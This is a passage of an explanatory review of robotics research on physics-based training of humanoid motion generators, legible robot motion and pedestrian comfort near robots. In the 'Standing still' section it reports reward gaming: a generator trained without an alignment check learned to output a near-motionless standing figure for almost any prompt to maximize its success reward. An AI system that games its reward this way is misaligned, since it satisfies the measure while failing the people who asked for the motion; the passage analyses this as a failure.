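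The controller that attempts the motions was trained in two stages on recorded human movement. A "teacher" controller first learned using information that only a simulator can supply, such as exact friction and motor strength. A "student" then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions using only measurements available on a real robot. The main reward is 1 if the student completes the motion in the simulator IsaacGym and 0 if it fails. An attempt fails if the robot loses its balance or if, at any moment, the robot's average distance from the reference exceeds half a meter.

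A reward of 0 does not show why a motion failed. In Araújo and colleagues' tests, one version of a turning motion succeeded in 14% of attempts when the robot had to start at the first frame and in 100% when it started 49 frames later. A binary reward would penalize the whole turn for the failed attempts, although the problem was getting into the opening pose.

A second reward checks that the motion still matches the instruction. It uses two encoders, one for text and one for motion, trained to place a motion close to its description in a shared space. The team tried two versions of this reward: a text check, which measures the distance between the generated motion and the instruction, and a recording check, which measures the distance between the generated motion and a human recording of the same action. The success reward has a weight of 10 and the alignment reward a weight of 2.

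Yue and colleagues train the generator on these rewards with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Older algorithms such as PPO train an extra network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each motion with the others generated from the same instruction:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of motion $i$, $G$ is the group size and $A_i$ is the "advantage", which is positive for motions that scored above the group average. Suppose only the success reward counted and 5 of the 20 motions succeeded. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. A lone success among 20 would get 4.36, so rare successes have a strong influence. If all 20 succeed or all 20 fail, the success reward is the same for every motion, and only differences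 in the alignment check affect the advantages.

The generator then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_i\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x_i\mid c)}.$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the generator that produced the group, and $\rho_i$ measures how much more or less likely motion $x_i$ has become since then. The "clip" function keeps $\rho_i$ within $\epsilon$ of 1. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, making a good motion more than 20% more likely would not increase the objective any further. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference generator.

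The following results are for the CMU collection of recorded human motion. Top-1 retrieval is another name for retrieval precision, which the previous section used to measure how well a motion matches its text.

| Generator | Success, IsaacGym | Success, MuJoCo | Top-1 retrieval | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Ordinary training on motions the controller could follow | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 4.11 |
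| RLPF with the recording check | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 3.61 |
| RLPF with the text check | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 8.23 |
| RLPF without an alignment check | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 32.53 |

With the recording check, success in IsaacGym rises from 0.43 to 0.95. Simply training on motions that the controller could follow reaches only 0.57. Both the controller and the generator had trained in IsaacGym, so the team repeated the test in MuJoCo, whose physics they consider closer to the real world. Success there rises only to 0.75.

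Before fine-tuning, the generator did equally well in the two simulators. The gap of 20 percentage points appeared during training, so part of the improvement probably depends on how IsaacGym models contact and friction. RLPF may also have turned many motions that were sure to fail into borderline ones, which small differences in physics can make fail. Either way, 0.75 is the better guide to how a robot would perform. The paper provides videos of the physical G1 but no success rate.

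The text check reduced the average distance between motions and their descriptions from 4.17 to 3.65, close to the 3.54 of recorded motion, but top-1 retrieval fell and FID more than tripled. This could be a sign of over-optimizing the alignment score, since motions can get closer to their descriptions on average while becoming harder to tell apart and less like human movement.

### Standing still

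Without an alignment check, success on a larger collection, AMASS, reaches 0.99 in both simulators, but top-1 retrieval drops to 0.07 and FID rises to 41.97. The generator had learned to produce a standing figure that hardly moved for almost any prompt, and the controller followed it nearly perfectly.

Standing still earns a high success reward because a robot that stands doesn't lose its balance or stray half a meter from a reference that is also standing. The small penalty for drifting from the original generator did not prevent this behavior.

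The gap between the simulators also disappears, because standing is easy in both. Testing in a second simulator can expose a motion that depends on the quirks of the first, but not one that fails to match the instructions. If we judged only by the two success columns, the generator that stands would look like the best and most transferable.

Later systems guard against this from the start. *FlowHMR* (2026), which reconstructs human motion from video, combines a tracking reward with a reward for matching the recorded motion, because tracking alone may favor motions that are easy to execute but differ from the video. It also switches off the controller's ability to recover from failures, so a stumble lowers the reward.

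### PhysMoDPO: better on every reward

PhysMoDPO replaces RLPF's pass-or-fail reward with a measure of how much the controller has to change a motion. If $T(x)$ is the motion that the simulated body performs when the controller follows the reference $x$, the tracking distortion is

$$\Delta(x)=\lVert T(x)-x\rVert_2^2 .$$

If the reference raises a hand to 1.5 meters and the simulated hand reaches only 1.2, that coordinate adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the distortion for that frame. A motion that the body can perform exactly has zero distortion. Unlike a binary reward, this measure distinguishes small errors from large ones.

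Zhang and colleagues generate several motions for each condition, 12 in their text-to-motion experiments, and run each through a fixed DeepMimic controller. They then compute up to four rewards. The tracking reward is $-\Delta(x)$. The sliding reward penalizes each frame in which a foot is less than 5 centimeters from the floor but moves sideways faster than half a meter per second. The text reward comes from TMR, the matching network that SoPo also uses. If the user specifies a path for certain joints, a control reward measures how closely those joints follow it. The last three rewards apply to the executed motion $T(x)$, so a generator gets no credit for a wave that the robot fails to perform.

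For a motion to win a preference pair, it has to beat the other on every reward. Suppose the instruction is "walk forward and wave", with a path for the right hand. These four candidates and their scores are invented for illustration:

| Candidate | Distortion (lower is better) | Frames with sliding (lower) | Text match (higher) | Hand error (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady walk, clear wave | 0.04 | 2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |
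| B: skating walk, weak wave | 0.09 | 11% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| C: stands still | 0.01 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| D: energetic walk, large wave | 0.12 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.08 |

A beats B on all four, so A and B form a pair. C is the easiest to perform but the worst at following the instruction, while D follows the instruction best but is the hardest to perform, so neither can be paired with any other candidate. The generator therefore never learns from this rule to stand still when asked to walk, at least as long as the text and control rewards work.

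With a weighted sum, the winner would depend on the weights. If the score were text match minus 10 times the distortion, A would beat C by 0.31 to 0.20. With a factor of 20, standing still would win by 0.10 to −0.09. When Zhang and colleagues tried a weighted sum, FID was worse (1.61, compared with 1.17 for the strict rule), as were the other measures.

The strict rule discards many comparisons. If the three rewards varied independently, one motion would score higher on all three in a quarter of pairs, so about 16 of the 66 pairs formed by twelve candidates would be usable. Fewer remain if the goals conflict, as when a vigorous motion matches the text better but is harder to perform. The rule also provides no training signal about which of two such motions is the better compromise.

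Training combines DPO with a second loss that makes the generator imitate the winning motions. The second loss proved essential in tests with OmniControl, a generator that accepts both text and joint paths. DPO alone improved FID only from 5.82 to 5.28 and made the joints follow their paths less closely. Imitating the winners without DPO lowered FID to 2.63. The full method lowered it to 0.93 after three rounds, each with newly generated candidates and pairs.

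### How much it improved

All results in this table come from motions executed in simulation. The FID values for the two versions of OmniControl come from the same test, so they can be compared with each other, but not with the values for MotionStreamer, which use a different body and feature network.

| Starting generator | Measure | Before | Imitating winners only | PhysMoDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
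| Original OmniControl | FID | 5.82 | 2.63 | 0.93 |
| Original OmniControl | Top-3 retrieval | 0.6123 | 0.6875 | 0.7168 |
| Retrained OmniControl | FID | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Retrained OmniControl | Top-3 retrieval | 0.7584 | 0.7539 | 0.7549 |
| MotionStreamer, on the G1 | FID | 0.3033 | 0.3124 | 0.3029 |
| MotionStreamer, on the G1 | Top-3 retrieval | 0.7558 | 0.7430 | 0.7640 |

PhysMoDPO's large gains come from a generator that was not trained for the task it was tested on. The original OmniControl had learned to follow a path for one joint at a time, but it was tested on paths for a varying number of joints. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the kind of task used in the test, FID fell to 0.75 without any preference training, which is better than the 0.93 that PhysMoDPO achieved with the original version. Adding PhysMoDPO to the retrained generator improved FID slightly further,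 to 0.66, but slightly worsened text retrieval.

The gains are also small for MotionStreamer, which generates motion from text alone. On the simulated G1, top-3 retrieval rises from 0.7558 to 0.7640, and jerk, a measure of abrupt movement, falls by about 5%. Recorded human motion retargeted to the same robot scores 0.8475 on retrieval, still well above the improved generator. Zhang and colleagues had trained the generator on a simulated human body, but the gains carried over to the G1. The gains were larger for the original OmniControl, whose average error in following joint paths on the G1 fell by half.

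The team also ran motions on a real G1 and asked 20 people to compare the results. Each participant answered 80 questions, based on 40 robot videos per method. Each question showed an instruction and two videos, one from PhysMoDPO and the other from either OmniControl or MaskedMimic, a physics-based controller that can take text instructions directly. Participants chose the better video on text match, smoothness and stability, or said the two were similar. They favored PhysMoDPO over both alternatives on all three criteria.

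This is stronger evidence than a vote on animated figures, because participants saw what the robot did after retargeting and control. But the study did not include the version trained only to imitate winners, so it cannot show whether the preference pairs made a visible difference. Participants watched videos instead of standing near the robot.

### Whose preference?

In PhysMoDPO, no human supplies a training label. DPO needs only a winner and a loser, and its formula is the same whether a person or a program chose them. People's judgments enter indirectly, through the descriptions used to train TMR and through choices such as the sliding threshold of half a meter per second. The user study took place after training, so it did not influence the generator. The method optimizes how well a simulated body can carry out an instruction, not whether people like the resulting motion. *ViT-H* tested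 whether people do with 20 volunteers, who chose the motions generated after its simulator-based training over those from before in 58.7% of comparisons.

A fixed controller's weaknesses also affect what the generator learns. If the controller handles quick turns badly, a generator trained on its results will learn to avoid them, even if a better controller could perform them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the controller can introduce biases, and suggest using models validated by people. They also note that their setup mainly covers movement on flat ground, and they removed motions that need support from an object, such as climbing stairs. On their project page, they show a failure with highly dynamic motion, for the instruction "the person jumped and did a twist and landed on their feet."

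How much the choice of controller matters is an open question. Yue and colleagues trained RLPF with a reward based on a different controller, PHC, then tested the generator with the original controller. Success on CMU was 0.91 in IsaacGym and 0.65 in MuJoCo, compared with 0.95 and 0.75 when the same controller was used for both training and testing. PhysMoDPO's real-robot videos also used a different controller from the one used in training. In October 2026, *ViT-H* provided the broadest test so far, executing the generated motions with three controllers not used in training. Success rates rose with all three. Much of what a generator learns from one controller therefore seems to transfer to others.

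Ling and colleagues are more critical. In GenTrack, published in August 2026, they used a fixed controller to select motions for further training, and the success rate rose from 92.58% to 96.97%. They call the higher figure "misleading" and argue that the generator had adapted to one controller's biases and drifted toward easy motions. But ProtoMotions selected the motions and a different controller, SONIC, measured success, so a bias specific to ProtoMotions would not explain the gain. A drift toward easy motions could explain it, though the evidence for that drift is slight. FID worsened from 0.023 to 0.028, and top-1 retrieval fell from 0.774 to 0.771.

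To solve this, they alternate between training the generator and training the controller, so that the standard changes as the controller improves. With SONIC, this improved text retrieval and gave a success rate of 94.43%. Training only the generator, with the same reward and safeguards, gave 93.95%. Alternating therefore added little to the generator's success rate, but it made the controller better at following motions it had not seen.

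RLPF and PhysMoDPO simulate the body alone on an empty floor, so neither penalizes a waving arm for sweeping through the place where someone would stand. A robot that hit a bystander while executing its motion correctly would still get a perfect tracking score. Using a different or better controller would not change this, because the simulation would still have no person in it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills*, extend this approach to two humanoids. Their system, DIGHT, generates interactions such as a handshake or a pat on the shoulder and has a controller perform both parts in a simulator. The team builds separate preference pairs for tracking, friction, floating, the presence of contact and its quality, so a motion can be useful without winning on all of them. A motion wins on contact quality if the body parts that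 touch, the duration of contact and the force are closer to those in a recorded interaction.

This reduced contact errors, which single-robot training cannot detect. In interactions that called for contact, the share of intended contacts that occurred rose from 52% to 64%. The share of all contacts that were intended rose from 38% to 47%, so more than half were still between the wrong body parts. The simulator also measures force, but the target force comes from a controller performing the recorded interaction in the same simulator. Nobody being touched rates that force, so if the controller gives a hard pat when reproducing a recorded pat on the shoulder, a hard pat counts as correct.

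## Motion that shows its goal: the HERB experiments and later generators

A controller can follow a reach perfectly in simulation while a person across the table cannot tell which object the arm is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can infer the goal from the motion. Its experiments confirmed that the two qualities can require different movements.

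Legibility is easier to check than naturalness because an observer's guess about the goal is either right or wrong. Researchers can stop a movement partway and ask observers where it is heading, so they don't need to ask which movement people prefer.

### What an observer infers from half a reach

The observer model assumes that people expect others to act efficiently. It gives every trajectory $\xi$ a cost $C[\xi]$, which is low for movements that an observer would expect. For reaches across a table, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, add up the squared speed over time:

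$$C[\xi]=\frac{1}{2}\int \lVert\xi'(t)\rVert^2\,dt.$$

The most predictable reach is the cheapest one that arrives at the known goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal applies Bayes' rule. After seeing the hand move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, she gives each possible goal $G$ the probability

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G).$$

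$V_G(Q)$ is the minimum cost of reaching $G$ from $Q$, and $V_G(S)$ is the minimum cost from the start. $P(G)$ is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes less probable when the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

$$L(\xi)=\int_0^T f(t)\;P\big(G^*\mid \xi_{0:t}\big)\,dt,\qquad f(t)=\frac{2\,(T-t)}{T^2}.$$

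$T$ is the duration, and $\xi_{0:t}$ is the part of the movement the observer has seen by time $t$. The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when the goal of almost any reach is obvious.

Suppose two mugs stand 20 centimeters apart, and the robot's hand starts 40 centimeters in front of the midpoint between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand mug, but the observer initially considers both mugs equally likely. If distance is measured in units of 10 centimeters and the rest of the reach always takes one unit of time, $V_G(Q)$ is half the squared distance from the hand to the mug.

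Halfway along a straight reach, the hand is 5 centimeters to the right of center. Half the squared distance is 2.125 for the right mug and 3.125 for the left. The other terms cancel, because the hand started equally far from both mugs and the cost of the path so far is the same for either goal. The observer's belief in the right mug is therefore

$$\frac{e^{-2.125}}{e^{-2.125}+e^{-3.125}}=0.73.$$

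If the hand instead swings out and is 15 centimeters to the right of center at the halfway point, the value for the right mug is still 2.125, but the value for the left mug rises to 5.125. The belief becomes 0.95 because the hand is farther from the left mug than on the straight reach, though no closer to the right one.

| Forward distance covered | Weight | Straight reach: offset to the right | Belief in right mug | Curved reach: offset to the right | Belief in right mug |
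|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 cm | 50% | 0 cm | 50% |
| 25% | 3 | 2.5 cm | 62% | 10 cm | 88% |
| 50% | 2 | 5 cm | 73% | 15 cm | 95% |
| 75% | 1 | 7.5 cm | 82% | 15 cm | 95% |

With these weights, the average score is 0.61 for the straight reach and 0.75 for the curved one. The curved reach shows the robot's goal earlier but is less predictable, with a trajectory cost of 11.2 compared with 8.5 for the straight reach.

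The beliefs also depend on how closely the observer is watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) models inattention by dividing the costs by a number that grows with distraction. Dividing by 2 would lower the two halfway beliefs to 62% and 82%.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

In this example, moving the hand farther to the right always raises the score. An offset of 30 centimeters at the halfway point would raise the belief to 99.8%, and a meter would raise it further. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and this cost, an optimizer can make a movement arbitrarily unpredictable while its legibility score keeps rising. At some point, a real observer would stop comparing the mugs and wonder whether the robot was broken. This is over-optimization of a hand-written formula rather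 than a reward model.

They improve the legibility score only within what they call a trust region, the set of trajectories whose cost stays within a limit, $C[\xi]\le\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The optimizer starts from the most predictable reach and changes it in small steps that raise the score. Once the cost reaches the limit, the optimizer removes the part of each step that would raise the cost further. In the mug example, a limit of 10 would rule out the curved reach and a limit of 12 would allow it. The constraint limits how far a movement departs from what people expect, unlike the drift penalty in preference training, which limits how far a generator moves from its earlier version.

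The formula does not determine the right value of $\beta$, so Dragan and Srinivasa looked for it experimentally. They recruited 320 people online and analyzed 297 responses. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving toward one of two goals and stopped the video as soon as they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Each of seven groups saw a different version of the motion, ranging from the most predictable path to one with a limit of $\beta = 320$.

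Scores rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped improving, but they did not fall significantly even at 320. At 320, however, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, a split that was not visible in the average. This suggests that the middle of the movement confused them. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of the path. Viewers were more confident and more often correct at 40 than at either extreme. At 320, they were more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

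The best limit applies only to that dot and that scene, and other scenes leave less room for exaggeration. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a swing to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for a neighboring object. Near an obstacle, the optimizer may bring the hand closer to the obstacle than people expect, because the detour helps distinguish the goals. If the obstacle were someone's shoulder, making the reach more legible could make it less safe.

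The formula also assumes an observer who sees the whole movement. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that a person's viewpoint biases what she perceives. A sideways swing that is obvious from in front of the robot may be hard to see from the side, because the hand moves mostly toward or away from the viewer.

### Tea orders with HERB

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether legibility helps someone working with a robot, which videos of a dot cannot show. They used HERB, a mobile robot with two arms at Carnegie Mellon University. Eighteen people from the local community, aged 18 to 61, prepared tea orders with it. HERB reached for one of four colored cups while each participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching color, so they could not start until they knew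 which cup it was reaching for.

Each person did the task once with each of the three types of motion, and the researchers varied the order. The legible and predictable reaches came from the formulas above. The third type, "functional" motion, only had to reach the cup without a collision. It came from a planner that searches for a path by random sampling, and the arm often twisted and turned. The team generated several such paths and used the least legible, so the results show functional motion near its worst. Reaches of all three types took the same time.

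Every round had four orders. Participants knew that HERB would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they only had to guess on the first and third orders. The third order was the main test because the back cups were close together, while the front cups were far apart. The researchers measured the time from the start of HERB's movement until the participant named the right color or reached for the right ingredients.

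On that order, participants inferred the goal 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took by far the longest with functional motion. On the first order, legible and predictable motion worked equally well, because a direct reach toward a cup that stands apart already makes the goal clear.

The gain did not clearly carry over to the whole task. Fifteen people finished the order sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. In videos, some people guessed correctly, started work, and then looked back at the robot to make sure. They may have needed more practice than three short rounds gave them before they trusted an early guess.

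Twelve participants chose the legible program as their favorite. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the predictable one, which contradicts the theory. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people had come to see the motion that was easiest to work with as the one they would have expected. To check, they asked 16 other people to imagine the reach and then choose between two videos, without having to guess a goal. These people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. Ratings collected after a shared task may therefore partly reflect how well the task went, even when the question is about the movement itself.

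### Legible motion need not feel safer

The participants rated safety and comfort with statements such as "I feel safe working next to the robot." Legible and predictable motion got the same ratings. Functional motion scored significantly lower than both, so the scale was sensitive enough to detect a difference. The equal ratings did not surprise Dragan and colleagues, because knowing what a robot intends does not necessarily make someone feel safer. They also suspected that participants trusted the robot too much because the study took place in a laboratory. With only 18 participants, the study could have missed a small improvement.

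Goyal and colleagues found something similar with a robot that moved past people instead of reaching for cups. In their first study, 45 people walked back and forth in a narrow hallway while a wheeled robot, the Stretch 2, came toward them. Each person encountered the robot running five versions of its navigation software. One version made the robot's destination legible, three made the side on which it would pass legible, and one had no legibility term. Two of the three passing-side versions adjusted the side to the person's movement.

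The version that signaled its destination got the worst average ratings, 3.09 for discomfort on a nine-point scale and 4.62 for competence. People in a hallway already know that an oncoming robot is going to the other end. They need to know whether it will get out of their way, and several participants said that this version ignored where they were. The version that signaled a randomly chosen side averaged 2.95 for discomfort, and the version that adjusted its side to the person had the lowest average, 2.30. However, none of the four legible versions differed significantly in discomfort from the version without a legibility term, which averaged 2.53.

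Compared with the version without legibility, both adaptive versions did seem more competent and let people walk more smoothly, and participants thought one of the two was less likely to bump into them. Goyal and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which motion that revealed intent increased perceived safety. The effect probably depends on what the motion reveals. A person may feel less comfortable when a robot's motion makes clear that it is about to take her path, and she will also react to other things, such as the robot's distance and speed.

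### Legibility in diffusion models

The HERB planner needs a formula for what people expect. Newer systems are designed to learn legible motion from demonstrations, and none of the three below uses preference pairs.

Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*, start with a diffusion policy, a model that generates a robot's next actions by removing noise. Their training data include many ways of reaching each goal, some direct and some with a wide swing. At run time, the model predicts the noise three times: for the target $g^*$, for the opposing goal $g^-$, and with no goal. It then combines the predictions:

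$$\bar\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(g^*)-\alpha w\,\epsilon(g^-)-(1-\alpha)w\,\epsilon(\varnothing).$$

The published equation repeats $g^*$ in the second term, but the text describes guidance away from $g^-$. The subtraction pushes the actions away from those that would suit the wrong goal. On a real arm reaching for one of two blocks, the team used $w=5$ and $\alpha=0.9$, so the model added 6 times the target prediction, then subtracted 4.5 times the opposing prediction and 0.5 times the prediction made without a goal. ECHO uses a similar method to make a motion follow its text more closely.

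Guidance this strong can push the robot into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. The method therefore reduces $w$ after each batch of actions. On the real arm, $w$ was halved each time, so the robot exaggerated its motion at first and then reached normally.

To measure legibility, Bronars and colleagues divide each squared distance between the hand and the wrong block by its time step, so that early separation counts more, and add up the results. They scale the total so that the most legible demonstration scores 1. The real arm averaged 0.68 with guidance and 0.42 without it, and reached its target 97% of the time in both cases. In simulation, the average was 1.14, higher than any demonstration. Like the original formula without a cost limit, this score keeps rising as the hand moves away from the wrong block. The experiments with the dot suggest observers may not find such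 extreme movements clearer.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) let the user set how legible the motion is, from −1 to 1. They treat each goal as the center of a bell curve and compute the probability of the true goal from the hand's position alone. With a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, this calculation reproduces the beliefs in the mug example exactly. They generate many curved paths and rank them by this probability. One diffusion model learns to draw a path with a requested rank, and a second turns the path into robot actions.

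At the maximum setting, its scores roughly matched those of Legibility Diffuser, and measured legibility rose smoothly with the setting. Shi and colleagues describe −1 as the most ambiguous motion and 0 as the most predictable. But because the scale comes from a ranking, 0 is the middle of the collection, which need not be the most direct path. A path that first swings toward the wrong goal also ranks below a straight one, so the lowest settings may mislead an observer instead of leaving her undecided.

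In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) make the robot exaggerate its motion only when the scene is ambiguous. They train a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations and freeze it. They then train two small networks to adjust its output, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the program draws an ellipse around the area between the robot and its target. If the ellipse contains another possible goal, the program uses the network for legible motion. Otherwise, it uses the one for efficient motion. The HERB results support this approach, since legible motion saved no time when the cups were far apart.

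The next table gives their results for block reaching, scaled to the range of the demonstrations. Separation is the distance from the wrong block, weighted toward early steps. Efficiency is higher for shorter paths. The team had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser and chose its settings.

| Method | Ambiguous: separation | Ambiguous: efficiency | Clear: separation | Clear: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
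| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned policy | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The style-conditioned policy exaggerates less than Legibility Diffuser in ambiguous scenes and takes the shortest paths in clear ones. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score that gives efficiency more weight as the goals get farther apart. They chose that weighting themselves, so the score does not measure how much extra movement an observer would accept in order to guess the goal earlier. On a real arm, the policy took an average of five seconds to compute a trajectory, a delay that neither measure includes.

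The papers on these three systems evaluate the motions only with formulas and leave tests with people to future work, although asking viewers to stop a video and name the goal would be an easy way to start.

### Gaze, torso and steps

The studies above used arms, a wheeled robot and a dot. A humanoid gives an observer much more to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues warn more generally that results from other robots don't fully capture the constraints of a humanoid body.

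The first difficulty is finding a cost function that matches what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa applied their method to an arm with seven joints, and the hand's path looked much as it had in two dimensions. But they cautioned that nobody knew what people expect of an elbow or a wrist, and that observers differ in what they consider efficient. For a humanoid, the formula would also need people's expectations about the head, the torso and the feet. Current generators may not fully specify how these parts move. MoMask's 22 joint positions, for example, do not determine which way the face is turned.

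The closest evidence on whole-body signals comes from Spot, a four-legged robot. In *Do Robots Need Body Language* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people short videos and asked what the robot would do next. In some videos, Spot leaned or moved a limb in the direction it would turn, or crouched to let a pedestrian pass. In others, it used lights, a written message or a voice.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
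|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Voice | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

With six possible answers, 14% is no better than guessing, so body movement did convey information. But the comparison favored text and voice, because both named the action that viewers had to choose and because the designers had not optimized the body movements for legibility.

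Better predictions did not make people more confident. Average confidence was about 4.2 out of 7 with body movement and 4.7 with no signal, and trust did not differ significantly between conditions. Viewers may have noticed that the posture meant something without being sure what. If so, legible posture in a humanoid could help people guess correctly but still leave them hesitant, as some of HERB's partners were.

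Cohen and colleagues also tested contradictory signals, such as a body turning left while a message announced a right turn. Confidence fell more when the body contradicted a light, text or voice than when two of those contradicted each other. A humanoid could produce contradictory signals through its movements alone, because it also moves to keep its balance. It may lean left to counterbalance an arm that reaches right, or take a step unrelated to its goal. A legibility score computed from the hand alone would miss these movements, as would one computed from the reference motion if the whole-body controller added the lean or step during execution.

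## A robot passing a pedestrian: measuring comfort

A pedestrian who can tell which side a robot will pass on may still dislike how close it comes or how fast it moves. Researchers can't check her comfort against a right answer, as they can her guess about the robot's goal, so they ask her, watch what she does or measure how her body reacts. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) asked people how comfortable they felt, then tested whether the robot's movement alone could predict their answers.

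### From personal space to six variables

Most earlier work measured comfort by distance, using zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described for encounters between people. Intimate space extends to about 45 centimeters, personal space to 1.2 meters and social space to about 3.6 meters. These zones fit robots poorly. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), 40 people walked up to a NAO, a small humanoid standing at about their eye level, and came within 48 centimeters on average. That is near the inner edge of a human's personal zone, but outside a personal zone scaled down to the robot's size. In *Come Closer* (2023), even people who avoided interacting with a robot receptionist stood as near as 78 centimeters. According to earlier studies summarized in *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021), nervous people want more room,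 machine-like robots may come closer, and the distance people accept shrinks over the first one or two sessions.

Jafari and colleagues used a Scout Mini, a wheeled platform with cameras and laser sensors, in a hallway 3.2 meters wide. Thirty-two volunteers, with an average age of about 26, each walked toward it five times. The robot always moved at 1.4 meters per second, roughly walking pace, for half of them and at 2.8 for the other half. The volunteers believed that the robot was driving itself, but an operator steered it by remote control. They rated each encounter on a scale from 1, the most dangerous, to 5, the most comfortable, which had no obvious rating for someone who felt safe but crowded.

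The researchers used distance correlation to compare the ratings with six variables. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and detects curved relationships as well as straight ones.

| Variable | Correlation with comfort | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum projected time to collision | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Robot speed | 0.214 | below 0.001 |
| Distance at the minimum projected time | 0.196 | 0.033 |
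| Sideways distance while passing | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 |

Projected time to collision is roughly how long the robot and the pedestrian would take to meet if they kept closing the gap at their current rate. If they are 2 meters apart and the pedestrian walks toward the robot at 1.3 meters per second, the time is 0.74 seconds when the robot approaches at 1.4 meters per second and 0.49 seconds when it approaches from the same distance at 2.8.

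Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort rose steeply at minimum distances of around half a meter and then leveled off. The p-values probably overstate how certain these relationships are, because the tests count up to 158 encounters from only 32 people. The speed comparison is between two groups of 16 people.

### What an odds ratio of 3.67 means

To build predictors, the team counted a rating of 4 or 5 as comfortable and anything lower as uncomfortable. The distance predictor predicts comfort if the robot never comes within a meter. The time predictor does so if the projected time to collision never falls below 0.7 seconds. The composite predictor divides each of the six variables into ranges worth 0, 1 or 2 points, which the researchers assigned by looking at plots of the ratings. It predicts comfort when the total is at least 4 out of a possible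 12.

Of the 145 encounters with complete data, people rated 95 comfortable and 50 uncomfortable.

| Predictor | Share comfortable when it predicted comfort | Share comfortable when it did not | Odds ratio | Correct overall | Uncomfortable encounters it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 47 of 62 (76%) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 2.28 | 57% | 35 of 50 |
| Time | 32 of 42 (76%) | 63 of 103 (61%) | 2.03 | 50% | 40 of 50 |
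| Composite | 64 of 82 (78%) | 31 of 63 (49%) | 3.67 | 66% | 32 of 50 |

When the composite predicted comfort, 64 encounters were comfortable and 18 were not, which gives odds of 3.56 to 1. When it did not, 31 were comfortable and 32 were not, which gives odds of 0.97 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 3.67, but comfort was only 1.6 times as likely when the composite predicted it (78% versus 49%). A prediction of comfort raises the chance of a comfortable encounter from 66%, the rate across all encounters, to 78%.

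A program that always answered "comfortable" would be right 95 times out of 145. The composite was right 96 times, and the other two predictors did worse than the constant answer. The composite is still more useful than a constant answer, because it caught 32 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, at the cost of a false alarm in 31 of the 95 comfortable ones. The time predictor caught 40 but raised 63 false alarms. (The paper's own performance table appears to swap precision and recall, so these figures come from its counts.)

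Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the predictors on the same data they used to design them, which usually overstates how well predictors work. The odds ratio is also imprecise, since a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 7.5.

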